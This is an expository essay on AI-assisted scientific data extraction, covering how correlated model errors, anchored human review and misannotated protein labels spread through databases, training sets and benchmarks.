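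Reviewers can catch a missing detail more easily than a missing entry. They know what to look for when an entry reads "temperature: not specified", but if the model has overlooked a whole experiment, there is no entry to prompt a search. Fort and Sagot mention an earlier study of names in text, by Fort and other colleagues, in which annotators tended to overlook names that the program had not marked. Part-of-speech tagging avoids this problem because every word needs a tag, but curation has no such safeguard.

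### Recording the human answer first

The most direct way to prevent anchoring is to hide the model's answer until the person has recorded their own. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) describes collecting comparisons between research methods from published papers this way. People first found and extracted all the comparisons. GPT-4 then located the evidence for each one, checked the numbers against the source and reported whether it agreed. A person settled every disagreement.

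Suppose a curator working alone gets 8 of 100 values wrong, a model gets 10 wrong, and they make the same mistake on three values. Comparing the two lists reveals 12 disagreements, which someone can settle by opening the papers, but misses the three shared errors. If the curator had instead checked the model's list and caught half its errors, five would have remained. However, the curator has to read the papers in full to make an independent list, which gives up most of the time the model could have saved.

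Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used the same order in *WhoSaidIt*, a study at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators first decided what short sentences implied about the speaker, for example that the person was an adult or a vegetarian, and only then saw the model's output. A senior expert reviewed some of the disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

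Gao and colleagues also compared the company's older, routine annotations with the final labels. The older annotations had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but their recall was often only about 0.5. The model found some examples that people had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The true recall was probably higher, because the sample deliberately included many disagreements and the labelling rules had since changed. No comparison group saw the model's answers first, so we can't tell how much anchoring the procedure prevented.

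Where two people already extract the same data, a model could replace one of them. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, by Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, proposes that one person and one AI tool extract data separately, and that a second person compares the results. The two tools they tested had precision and recall of about 89–92%, so the second person would have a manageable number of differences to settle.

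An approach that takes less work is to withhold only the suggestions that are likely to be wrong. *Automated Quality Assurance for LLM-Assisted Evidence Extraction in Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested software that sorts a model's answers into three groups. Of 272 answers, the software accepted 116 without human review, sent 154 to a person and suppressed two. The developers estimate that this takes a third less effort than checking every answer. They report an overall accuracy of 98.2%, which amounts to five errors in 272 answers. But the 116 accepted answers, of which 95.7% were correct, already contained five errors, so the overall figure holds only if people correct every mistake in the answers they receive. Two suppressed answers are also too few to show much about whether hiding suggestions reduces anchoring.

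Keeping reviewers alert might help as well. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians said they checked an average of about 70% of their AI-drafted text. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had encountered errors checked more. Planting occasional errors and telling reviewers which ones they missed could also lead them to check more, although a survey can't show that encountering errors caused the extra checking.

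Counting how often reviewers change a model's answers is not enough to measure anchoring. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool that helps experts judge the risk of bias in clinical trials, and whose developers can count these changes. The paper acknowledges that the count doesn't show whether seeing the model's answers influenced the experts. A low count could mean that the model was accurate or that the experts were not checking.

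A database's managers could test these explanations with their own curators. They could take a set of AI-extracted entries, plant misread units and values from the wrong enzyme, and leave out some records. Half the curators would check the entries, and the other half would extract the data themselves before seeing them. Comparing the errors that remain and the hours worked in each group would show how much the blind procedure helps with each type of error and how much time it adds.

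## AI models checking other AI models

Few databases can afford to have a second person independently extract data from every paper. A second model costs far less. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro separately on eight surgical studies for a total of $3.22. At that price, a database could collect several sets of answers for each paper, but comparing them would reveal only the mistakes that the models don't share.

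### Seven models and eighteen papers on calcium binding

Heart muscle contracts when calcium binds to a protein called troponin C. In 2006 Steven Niederer and two co-authors published a table of how strongly the calcium binds, taken from 19 papers, many from the 1980s. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tested how well seven language models could reproduce that table.

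The researchers could obtain 18 of the papers, which covered 39 sets of experimental conditions. For each set, the models had to report the species, the temperature, the form of troponin, the measuring method, the magnesium concentration and two constants for binding strength. Every model received the same detailed, expert-written prompt and extracted the data from each paper five times.

The three most accurate models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) got an average of 92.6% of these facts right. The other four (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.7, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6) averaged 86.4%. The binding constants were easy, and the top three models got 97.1% of them right. The form of troponin was harder because the models had to work out which preparation a measurement came from. Overall, the seven models got it right only 80.7% of the time.

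The comparison also exposed several errors in the 2006 table, which had a faulty conversion between the two constants, a temperature of 25°C that should have been "room temperature", and magnesium concentrations attached to the wrong measurements. These errors were easy to spot because almost every model's answer differed from the table's.

Consensus works well here because a person compiled the table long before these models existed, so the models were unlikely to share its mistakes. But the table has been public for twenty years, and if the models were trained on it, they could have reproduced some of its errors instead of exposing them.

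Romanov and colleagues used a different task to measure the gain from combining models. The seven models read ten papers on brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, and answered 23 yes-no questions about what each paper reported. Two scientists answered the same questions, and the 79.1% of answers on which they agreed became the reference. The majority answer from five runs of one model matched the reference 89.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for a majority of three different models and 93.3% for a majority of five.

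Using five models instead of one removed more than a third of the errors. If the five had made mistakes independently at the same rate, the majority answer would have been right about 99% of the time. The test left out the questions on which the scientists disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

### What each kind of repetition can expose

Running the same model again exposes mistakes that vary from run to run. In the calcium test, 76.4% of a model's answers were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% were right in only some runs. Repetition can help only with that last group. Kimi K2.6 got 95.2% of the facts right in one run and about 79% in each of the others, so anyone who ran it only once could have badly misjudged its accuracy.

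Taking the majority of five runs raised the seven models' average accuracy from about 89% to 91%. Kimi gained 6.5 percentage points, while Gemini did slightly worse than its own average. A vote can lower accuracy because it discards a correct answer that appears in only two of the five runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found no apparent relation between a model's size and the correlation among its repeated ratings, so a larger model doesn't necessarily give more varied answers.

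Giving the same model another prompt can expose mistakes that come from the instructions. Romanov and colleagues attribute some failures on older papers to 1980s terminology that the expert's prompt did not cover. But a different prompt may be worse. When each model wrote its own prompt and applied it to eight of the papers, accuracy fell by 5.3 points for GPT-5.5 and 32.5 points for Gemini. The largest average drop, 27.5 points, was in identifying the measuring method. A database's managers could use such drops to find fields that need clearer definitions.

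Changing the prompt can also make a model check more carefully, within limits. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes a test in which two older models reviewed papers containing planted errors. They found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% when prompted to verify the content. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend.

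A different model can expose mistakes that come from the way the first model reads. On one 1987 paper in the calcium test, Claude Opus 4.7 got every fact wrong in all five runs, while Kimi averaged 94.3%. More runs with Opus would not have revealed the problem. On another paper from the same year, Gemini averaged 17.1% and GPT-5.5 got everything right. Different models can also fill in facts that the others missed, which a model that only checks existing entries may not do.

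Using different models doesn't help when the mistake is in the input they share. Two of the calcium papers were available only as scanned images, and text recognition corrupted the exponents. If a database converts a scan to text once and sends the result to five models, all five will copy the same wrong exponent. Giving one model the page image instead would offer some protection, though not against misprints in the paper itself.

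### How often different models make the same mistake

The largest measurements of shared errors between models come from multiple-choice tests, where matching wrong answers are easy to identify. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

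On the first leaderboard, how often two models' errors matched depended more on their accuracy than on whether they had the same developer. Having the same developer raised the share of matching errors by only about two percentage points. The fitted equation predicts that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give matching answers about 74% of the time when both were wrong.

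*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa except that the expected agreement depends on the models' accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 1%, for an expected agreement of 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, the score is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option.

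Goel's team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

The similarity also affects how models grade other models. Goel and colleagues found that nine models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. A database that uses one model to approve another's records, as Starling does, could overrate those records in the same way.

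Newer models share errors too. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Putting that into the formula for the effective number of annotators gives

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

The majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs, whereas three models with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 98%. Again, the developer made little difference. The average error correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three models from Google. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a somewhat larger gap on a mixture of tests, with correlations of 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families.

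Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models than with one another, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to a group of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, which was still worse than GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the small models made many more errors.

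High correlations may also come partly from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose two models are each right on 97% of yes-no questions, with independent errors, but the key is wrong on 5% of the questions. When the key is wrong, both models usually give the right answer and are marked wrong. Their measured accuracy falls to 92.3%, and their errors appear to correlate at 0.59, close to the figure for GPT, Claude and Grok. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random barely affected the correlation for their small models. But those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels mattered much less. The errors in Niederer's table would have had the same effect if nobody had checked it against the papers.

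An average correlation also doesn't show how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. Voting can't correct these errors, because none of the models gave the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models tested were wrong on the same 12.7% of them. Extraction is closer to this test, because it has no options from which a model might guess correctly.

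People's errors seem to be more varied. On the questions where Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent models, the corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. The comparison favours people, though, because the majority vote of 100 people decided the right answers, so when models consistently followed a different but reasonable interpretation, it counted as a shared error.

Some published figures measure how much models agree, rather than how often they make the same errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models labelling software were equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. But that calculation used the models' votes instead of their errors, so five models that were always right would have counted as one.

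We have less evidence from extraction, but results from Vivekanantha and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how correlated two models' errors are. Of 384 fields, GPT-5.2 got 25 completely wrong and Gemini got 21. If their errors were independent, both models would have been wrong in one or two of the same fields, but both were wrong in 15. The correlation is about 0.63, which makes the two models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. The estimate is imprecise because all eight studies were about the same kind of knee surgery, and one person graded the answers.

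Comparing the two models' answers would reveal the 16 fields in which only one model was completely wrong. Both were completely wrong in the other 15, and the comparison would reveal those only where their wrong answers differed. The published results don't show how many did. The paper's abstract reports that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the results table adds up to only 339 (88.3%), so the abstract makes the models look more complementary than they were.

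### Asking a model to check a finished table

A cheaper arrangement is to give a model the finished table and the source documents and ask it to find mistakes. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. They were reviewing documents on planning policies that affect health, and one reviewer had already extracted the data by hand. To test the model, they planted errors in the entries for ten documents by changing dates, listing the wrong policy objective for seven documents, inserting random sentences, and swapping the contents of some rows and columns.

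Claude was prompted to compare the table carefully with the documents. It found two of the 39 planted errors: one of the ten wrong dates and one of the four random sentences. The swaps had put the wrong text in 40 cells, and Claude reported that all 40 were correct and cited page numbers for them.

These page numbers could do more harm than a plain "correct", because they suggest that the model found the passage. A program that searched the cited page for the cell's text would detect the swapped rows, which contained text from other documents, but might miss the swapped columns.

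Claude's reports on the original table weren't much more useful. It suggested 53 changes, of which a reviewer thought 12 might improve the table. Many of the others repeated what was already there.

The researchers tested only one model, which is now old, and asked it to check many entries against several long documents at once. They did not repeat the test to see whether the results varied. A model that checked one entry at a time might have done better. Nobody appears to have run the same test on a newer model.

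Some newer models find many planted errors in a related task. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems reviewed astrophysics and machine-learning papers with 357 planted errors. The strongest systems, which included versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, found 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the open-weight models found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. These systems looked for mistakes within a paper, so the results don't show how well they would compare a table with its sources.

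The methods AI systems use to check papers could still be useful to a database. Claude Code found 91.1% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers by writing and running short programs to check the calculations. A system that had to retrieve the cited works found 46.7% of the citation errors in the same papers, while no other system found more than 26.7%. On the machine-learning papers, however, three other systems found slightly more of the citation errors than it did.

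Checks that don't involve rereading the source text are less likely to repeat a reader's mistakes. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* combined physical rules, comparisons between papers and a statistical model that predicts the property. In a simulated dataset, together they found 81% of the planted errors, and 85% of the values they flagged were wrong.

### Sending disagreements to experts

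A group of models that share many errors can still be more accurate than one of its members. In the organoid test, five different models did better than five runs of one. But the group often fails to beat its best member. On one dataset, Kohli's nine models together got 77.7% of answers right, while the best of them got 84.2%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best one. Curators without a gold standard may not know which model is best, but a vote at least keeps them from relying on a bad one.

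For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of those 15 models gave the right answer. A vote could not identify all of these answers, but an expert who saw where the models disagreed might.

Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, tested this use of disagreement on data extraction. Four models read 91 papers on AI for brain imaging and filled in 22 fields for each. The researchers compared the most common answer with an expert reference, first requiring the same wording and then accepting any answer with the same meaning:

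| How the four models answered | Items | Same wording as the reference | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agreed | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three agreed | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two agreed and the others each differed | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

Another 433 items had no single most common answer. The researchers estimated how much work it would save to accept unanimous answers, have a person quickly check those on which three models agreed, and review everything else in full. This would cut the work by about 59% if a quick check takes a fifth as long as a full review, and by about 54% if it takes half as long. The 43 wrong answers on which all four models agreed, about 2% of all items, would remain in the data.

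Agreement between models was much less informative for difficult fields. When all four models agreed on a simple field, 96.6% of their answers matched the reference word for word. For fields of medium difficulty, the figure was 73.2%. For the most difficult fields, such as how a study had validated its results, the models agreed unanimously on only 21 items, and eight of those matched. Some of the mismatches were differences in wording, but a cautious database could accept unanimous answers only for the simple fields, which would still spare the experts 524 items, about a quarter of the total.

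Disagreement among repeated runs of one model is also a useful warning. In the organoid test, the majority answer matched the scientists' 93.2% of the time when all five runs agreed, 65.0% when they split four to one, and 55.2% when they split three to two. The method is cheap, but it would not have flagged the paper that Opus got wrong every time.

Models also create work by returning entries nobody asked for. In the calcium test, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 1.9 extra entries for every one in the reference table, and Kimi produced 3.6. Most were real data from the papers but didn't answer the question. When several models add different extras, an expert has to sort through them before comparing the rest. The estimate of a 59% saving doesn't include that time because each paper had a fixed set of 22 fields.

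Experts should spend some of the time they save checking a random sample of the unanimous answers against the papers. A sample of 100 from Sanlier's 910 would contain about five errors on average. If most of the errors came from the same field, experts could check that field even when all the models agree.

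## What happens when automatic labels become training data

Wrong entries that pass every check stay in the database, and other models learn from them. Protein databases have the longest record of the effects, because programs have supplied most of their labels for decades.

### How a wrong label spreads

Laboratories can test only a tiny fraction of the proteins whose sequences they collect. When Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) wrote *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, UniProt held nearly 185 million sequences, and curators had reviewed about 0.3% of them. For most of the others, a program looks for a similar protein that already has a label and copies that label. This often works, since proteins with similar sequences tend to share an ancestor and have the same function. But changing a few amino acids can make an enzyme act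 on a different substance.

Suppose a program copies a label whenever two proteins match at 60% or more of their positions. Protein A has a label from a laboratory test. Protein B matches A at 70% of positions, C matches B at 70%, and D matches C at 70%. Every step satisfies the rule, so D ends up with A's label. If the differences fall at random, A and D match at only about 34% of positions (0.7³), so the program would not have copied the label from A to D directly. If each copy is right 90% of the time, and a wrong label never becomes right by accident, D's label has about a 73% chance of being correct (0.9³).

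The number of wrong labels grows too. Suppose B's label is wrong, three new proteins take their labels from B, and three more copy from each of those. The database now contains 13 wrong labels, and correcting B leaves 12 of them in place. A program that compares a new protein with several relatives and picks the most common label will find plenty of support for the mistake, even though most of the matching labels are copies. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* (Holliday, Bairoch and colleagues, 2015) uses the phrase "proof by repetition" for the assumption that the most numerous label is the right one.

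### Wrong labels in four databases

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009) measured misannotation among 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to 37 well-studied enzyme families. Curators maintain one of the four, Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt. Programs had annotated most of the sequences in TrEMBL (the rest of UniProt) and GenBank NR (an archive of sequences that laboratories submit). The fourth was KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways.

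The 37 families belong to six superfamilies, groups of related enzymes that share some of their chemistry but catalyse different reactions. Schnoes and colleagues checked whether each sequence fitted the patterns of both its superfamily and its family, contained the amino acids that the reaction needs, and resembled the family closely enough to belong to it. They counted a sequence as mislabelled if it failed any of these tests.

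Swiss-Prot's average error rate was zero or nearly zero in four of the six superfamilies. In the other three databases, the averages ranged from about 5% to 63%, depending on the superfamily. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong. TrEMBL, NR and KEGG usually had similar rates, but this agreement is weak evidence because many of their sequences and labels were identical.

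About 85% of the wrong labels in NR were too specific. These sequences were in the right superfamily, but the evidence didn't support the specific reaction in the label. One protein labeled "mandelate racemase" fit a different family, the fuconate dehydratases. Eleven very similar sequences in NR had the same wrong label, which probably spread by copying.

Almost none of the sequences that laboratories submitted in 1993 had wrong labels, but about 40% of those submitted in 2005 did. When the team later looked up 111 of the mislabelled NR entries, 107 had not changed, three had correct labels, and one had lost its label. NR is an archive, so its staff can't correct labels that belong to the submitting laboratories.

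The error rates look sound. A search of the literature found experiments that contradicted the team's verdict for only six of 1,155 supposedly mislabelled sequences, and later experiments on 27 proteins agreed with the team's classification in 26 cases. But the rates don't apply to protein databases in general, because these families were harder to label than most, since each has close relatives that catalyse other reactions.

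Manual review does not protect every protein family from wrong labels either. Silveira, de Melo-Minardi and colleagues (2014) point out in *ENZYMAP* that about 70% of Swiss-Prot's labels for one enzyme, adenosine deaminase, were wrong. They also describe a surface protein of the Nipah virus that Swiss-Prot listed as an enzyme until 2008. The protein closely resembles a group of viral enzymes in sequence and shape but has no enzyme activity.

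### A laboratory test of one enzyme class

Schnoes and colleagues used computers to check labels against earlier experimental results, whereas Rembeza and Engqvist made the proteins and tested them. They chose EC 1.1.3.15, a class of enzymes in BRENDA that use oxygen to convert a group of acids including lactate. BRENDA's curators take measurements from papers by hand, but the database imports its labels for untested proteins from UniProt. Only 17 of the 1,058 different sequences in the class had experimental support.

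The researchers picked 122 sequences to represent the whole class and had bacteria produce the proteins. Of these, 65 dissolved well enough to test. Twenty-four of the tested proteins contained the domain, or structural unit, that every known enzyme of the class has, and 14 of those worked as their label predicted. None of the 41 without the domain behaved like a typical member of the class, and the team showed that some of them catalysed one of four other reactions.

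The estimate that at least 78% of the class's labels are wrong comes from the share of its sequences that lack the usual domain. It extends the results for 41 proteins to more than 800. Some of the inactive proteins may have folded badly in the bacteria, so a negative result doesn't prove that the label is wrong. The estimate is still well supported, because the untested sequences it counts lack the domain and have little in common with any confirmed member. The true figure could also be higher, since 10 of the 24 proteins with the right domain showed no activity in the test.

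The class grew to 1,659 sequences over the next two and a half years. (The paper gives its earlier size as 601 in one place, but that seems to be the number added.) The number of sequences with the right domain fell by 11, so all the growth came from sequences that probably don't belong there, and their share of the class rose from 78% to 87%.

Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that the errors began with a few early experiments. When researchers discovered one of the other enzymes, they mistook it for a member of this class, and programs may then have copied the label to its relatives. Across BRENDA, about 18% of sequences match the nearest tested enzyme in their class at less than 25% of their positions. Many of these labels are probably wrong, though some unusual proteins may be labeled correctly.

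### What evidence codes preserve

In the Gene Ontology, the evidence code "inferred from direct assay" means that someone measured the function in an experiment, and "inferred from electronic annotation" means that a program assigned it. Holliday and colleagues recommend recording the source as well as the type of evidence. Curators who correct a label could then find everything copied from it.

A training set that keeps only sequences and labels loses all this. In EC 1.1.3.15, more than 98% of the labels would be inferences that look exactly like measurements, and a model would give them equal weight. If a developer set aside a random tenth of the class to test the model, only one or two of those 106 sequences would have experimental support. A model that had learned the copied mistake would match most of the test labels and score well. With the codes, the developer could keep the 17 supported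 sequences for the test, give the copies less weight in training, or drop every label that came from a discredited source.

Training only on experimental labels has a drawback, because they are scarce and unrepresentative. Of the 17 supported sequences, 14 come from eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals, while over 90% of the class is bacterial. Restricting the data to reviewed entries would still let in many non-experimental labels. In 2014, more than 70% of reviewed proteins had labels based on similarity to another protein, according to Holliday and colleagues.

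*AlphaFunctor* (2026) describes a protein function predictor trained on Swiss-Prot's labels, which exclude most automatic ones. The predictor scored lower when the developers tested it against a larger collection that includes automatic labels, partly because it had not learned to reproduce them. Adding those labels to the training data would probably raise this score, but the developers warn that it might make predictions worse for unfamiliar proteins.

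A label can be wrong even when its evidence code is correct. If Rembeza and Engqvist are right about how the errors in EC 1.1.3.15 began, the first wrong label was based on an experiment. Curators can also choose the wrong code, as one did for EcoCyc's entry on ArtQ.

### Random and concentrated errors

Whether a model repeats the errors in its training labels depends mostly on whether those errors form a pattern it can learn.

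A training set might label 1,000 proteins "yes" or "no" for some activity, with 100 of the labels wrong. One family of 125 proteins lacks the activity. If the errors fall at random, about 12 or 13 of them will be in this family. The other 112 or so labels will still be "no", so a model will probably learn the right answer for the family. If all 100 errors are in the family, 100 of its 125 labels will be "yes". The model will learn that the family has the activity and get every new member wrong as well.

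Testing on labels with the same errors hides the damage. This table compares a perfect model with one that answers "yes" for the whole family and is right about everything else:

| Model | True accuracy | Score if errors are random | Score if errors are all in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong about the family | 87.5% | 80% | 97.5% |

Random errors lower both scores but leave the better model ahead. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why this holds in general for yes-no labels. If a model's true error rate is *e* and a share *η* of the labels flip at random, the model's expected measured error rate is

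*η* + (1 − 2*η*)*e*.

If fewer than half the labels flip, a model with a lower true error rate will also have a lower measured one, given enough data. Errors concentrated in one family can reverse the models' ranking, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how much the pattern of errors matters. They trained a small model to make decisions about short messages, such as which department should handle a support request. A language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples. The researchers changed some of the training labels and then tested the model on 1,065 other messages whose labels they left alone:

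| Training labels changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% |
| 20%, each to the answer most easily confused with the right one | 79.4% |

Changing 20% of the labels to easily confused answers did almost as much harm as changing 40% at random. Khan and Misri ran each version with changed labels only once, and the result for 10% random errors is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 percentage points. They also used the test messages to decide which answers were easily confused, which may have made those errors look somewhat more harmful. Random errors also harm some models more than others. A simpler classifier that relied on short strings of words and letters lost about three percentage points when 10% of the labels were randomly wrong.

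Language models' errors seem closer to the harmful kind. A second model from a different family disagreed with 37 of the test labels, or 3.5%. Of these, 33 were for questions with named options, and the second model picked the easily confused answer in 16 of them, compared with about nine expected if it had chosen among the wrong options at random. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) likewise found that a language model's mistakes, unlike random flips, followed the relationships between classes.

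*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) shows that such mistakes can make a classifier much less accurate. In one task with several categories, a classifier reached 96% accuracy when trained on correct labels and 66% when trained on a small language model's labels. On two other datasets, classifiers trained on automatic labels consistently did badly on rare categories. Adding training examples helped less with automatic labels than with correct ones, as one would expect if the same errors kept recurring. A current model would make fewer mistakes than the one in this experiment, but the rest could still cluster in the rare categories.

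In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) put wrong labels only in small subgroups of the training data. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matches the bird, so the small subgroups were waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. One existing method tries to repair labels by comparing each picture with similar ones. Its accuracy on the group where it did worst fell from 88.1% when 10% of the small subgroups' labels were wrong to 7.5% when 60% were wrong. At 60%, most of the similar pictures in these subgroups also had wrong labels, so the repair method could spread errors in the same way as copying annotations between proteins. A new method, which gives more weight to training pictures that resemble a small set with trusted labels, still reached 78.3%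 at that error rate.

Concentrated errors do less harm if a model can't tell which examples belong to the affected group. For *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers took several sets of medical images and, in one group of patients, labelled 25% of those who had the condition as healthy. Accuracy didn't fall significantly where the groups were hard to tell apart in the images, because the model learned the right pattern from the other patients. Where the groups were easy to tell apart, results for the affected group got worse. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, a study of mammograms, Stanley, Mehta, Roschewitz and their co-authors (2025) found that the size of the group also mattered, as did whether the researchers had a set of correct labels for choosing the model's cutoff between "yes" and "no".

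Protein databases have little of this protection, because a model can easily recognise a family from its sequences. Extraction errors can also be concentrated in one family, since a paper often reports on a group of related enzymes and a misread unit can affect all the values taken from that paper.

Automatic labels can still be worth using. Starling's records, for example, improved one predictor's results on human labels. But model-generated data can also pass on traits that reviewers cannot see in its content.

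### Predictors that repeat the database

Some predictors of enzyme function mostly return what the database already contains. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) checked the output of DeepECTransformer, a program that had assigned EC numbers to 453 *E. coli* proteins of supposedly unknown function. They compared each prediction with databases and published experiments:

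| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 |
| Correct and new | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 245 |

For 121 of the 136, the program gave exactly the same EC number as UniProt, and 87% of these numbers were already in the version of UniProt it was trained on. A test that counted those as successes would have measured how well the program memorized its training data.

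Of the 245 contradicted predictions, 126 repeated a label that the program had also given to other proteins. It labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, although none resembles that family and experiments had shown that eight of them do something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that the program defaults to labels common in its training data when it can't find a useful pattern in the sequence. If so, every copy of a wrong label in the database makes the program more likely to predict it again. A curator could have rejected some of the predictions by asking whether they made sense. For example, the program predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* doesn't produce.

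These results don't show how many of the program's mistakes came directly from mistakes in UniProt. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. Its benchmark of 1,349 enzymes includes 148 whose labels researchers had corrected after experiments. Taking the most common label among an enzyme's closest relatives gave the right EC number for 72% of the whole benchmark but only 37% of the corrected enzymes. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to relatives that still carry the old labels.

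Five language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the corrected enzymes when they could choose which evidence to look up. They averaged 50%, apparently because they sometimes rejected an outdated label from a close relative. But on enzymes with more than one function, they averaged 85%, compared with 94% for simple copying. The two methods scored almost the same over the whole benchmark, so the overall score did not show the models' advantage where the database was out of date.

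Predictors can also learn a database's style. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes a language model trained on detailed curated entries to write protein descriptions. It sometimes got the main function right but added a substrate or mechanism that the curated entry didn't mention. According to the paper, the model had learned that good descriptions are specific, so it supplied details whether or not the sequence justified them. If a database accepted these descriptions, it would gain more of the overly specific labels that Schnoes and colleagues found. The model's most common mistake, which was worse, was to write a fluent and consistent description of an unrelated protein.

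### Wrong answers in test sets

Wrong labels also affect the tests developers use to compare models. Researchers found mistakes in popular test sets well before 2025, and recent audits show that newer and harder tests have them too.

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions that developers use to compare the strongest models. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which presents a checked and revised version of the exam, cites a July 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the original chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. If that estimate is right, a model that answered all the chemistry and biology questions correctly would score only about 70% on them. A much higher score would suggest that the model had memorised the answer key. Even after this checking, *HLE-Verified* keeps a separate set of questions whose answers remain in dispute.

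*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc, which tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patients' records. Five copies of an AI auditor examined the 1,047 test questions and flagged 279 answers (26.6%) as likely errors. Some of the original answers were based on the wrong detail from the record or combined the details incorrectly. Other questions could not be answered because the record lacked the necessary information.

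Clinicians reviewed seven of the flagged answers and agreed with the auditor each time, but seven is a small sample. If only two-thirds of the flags were right, there would still be about a 6% chance of the clinicians agreeing with all seven, and the auditor would have correctly flagged errors in about 18% of all the answers. The auditor may also have missed other errors.

Labeling mistakes can spread from one AI benchmark to the next, much as they do between protein database entries. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traces some wrong answers to older datasets whose labels the makers of newer benchmarks had copied without checking. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to their overall ability. Land applies it to models. If strong models tend to miss a question that weaker ones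 get right, the answer key may be wrong. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the others. The method can also identify models that match the wrong answers suspiciously often, possibly because they saw the benchmark during training.

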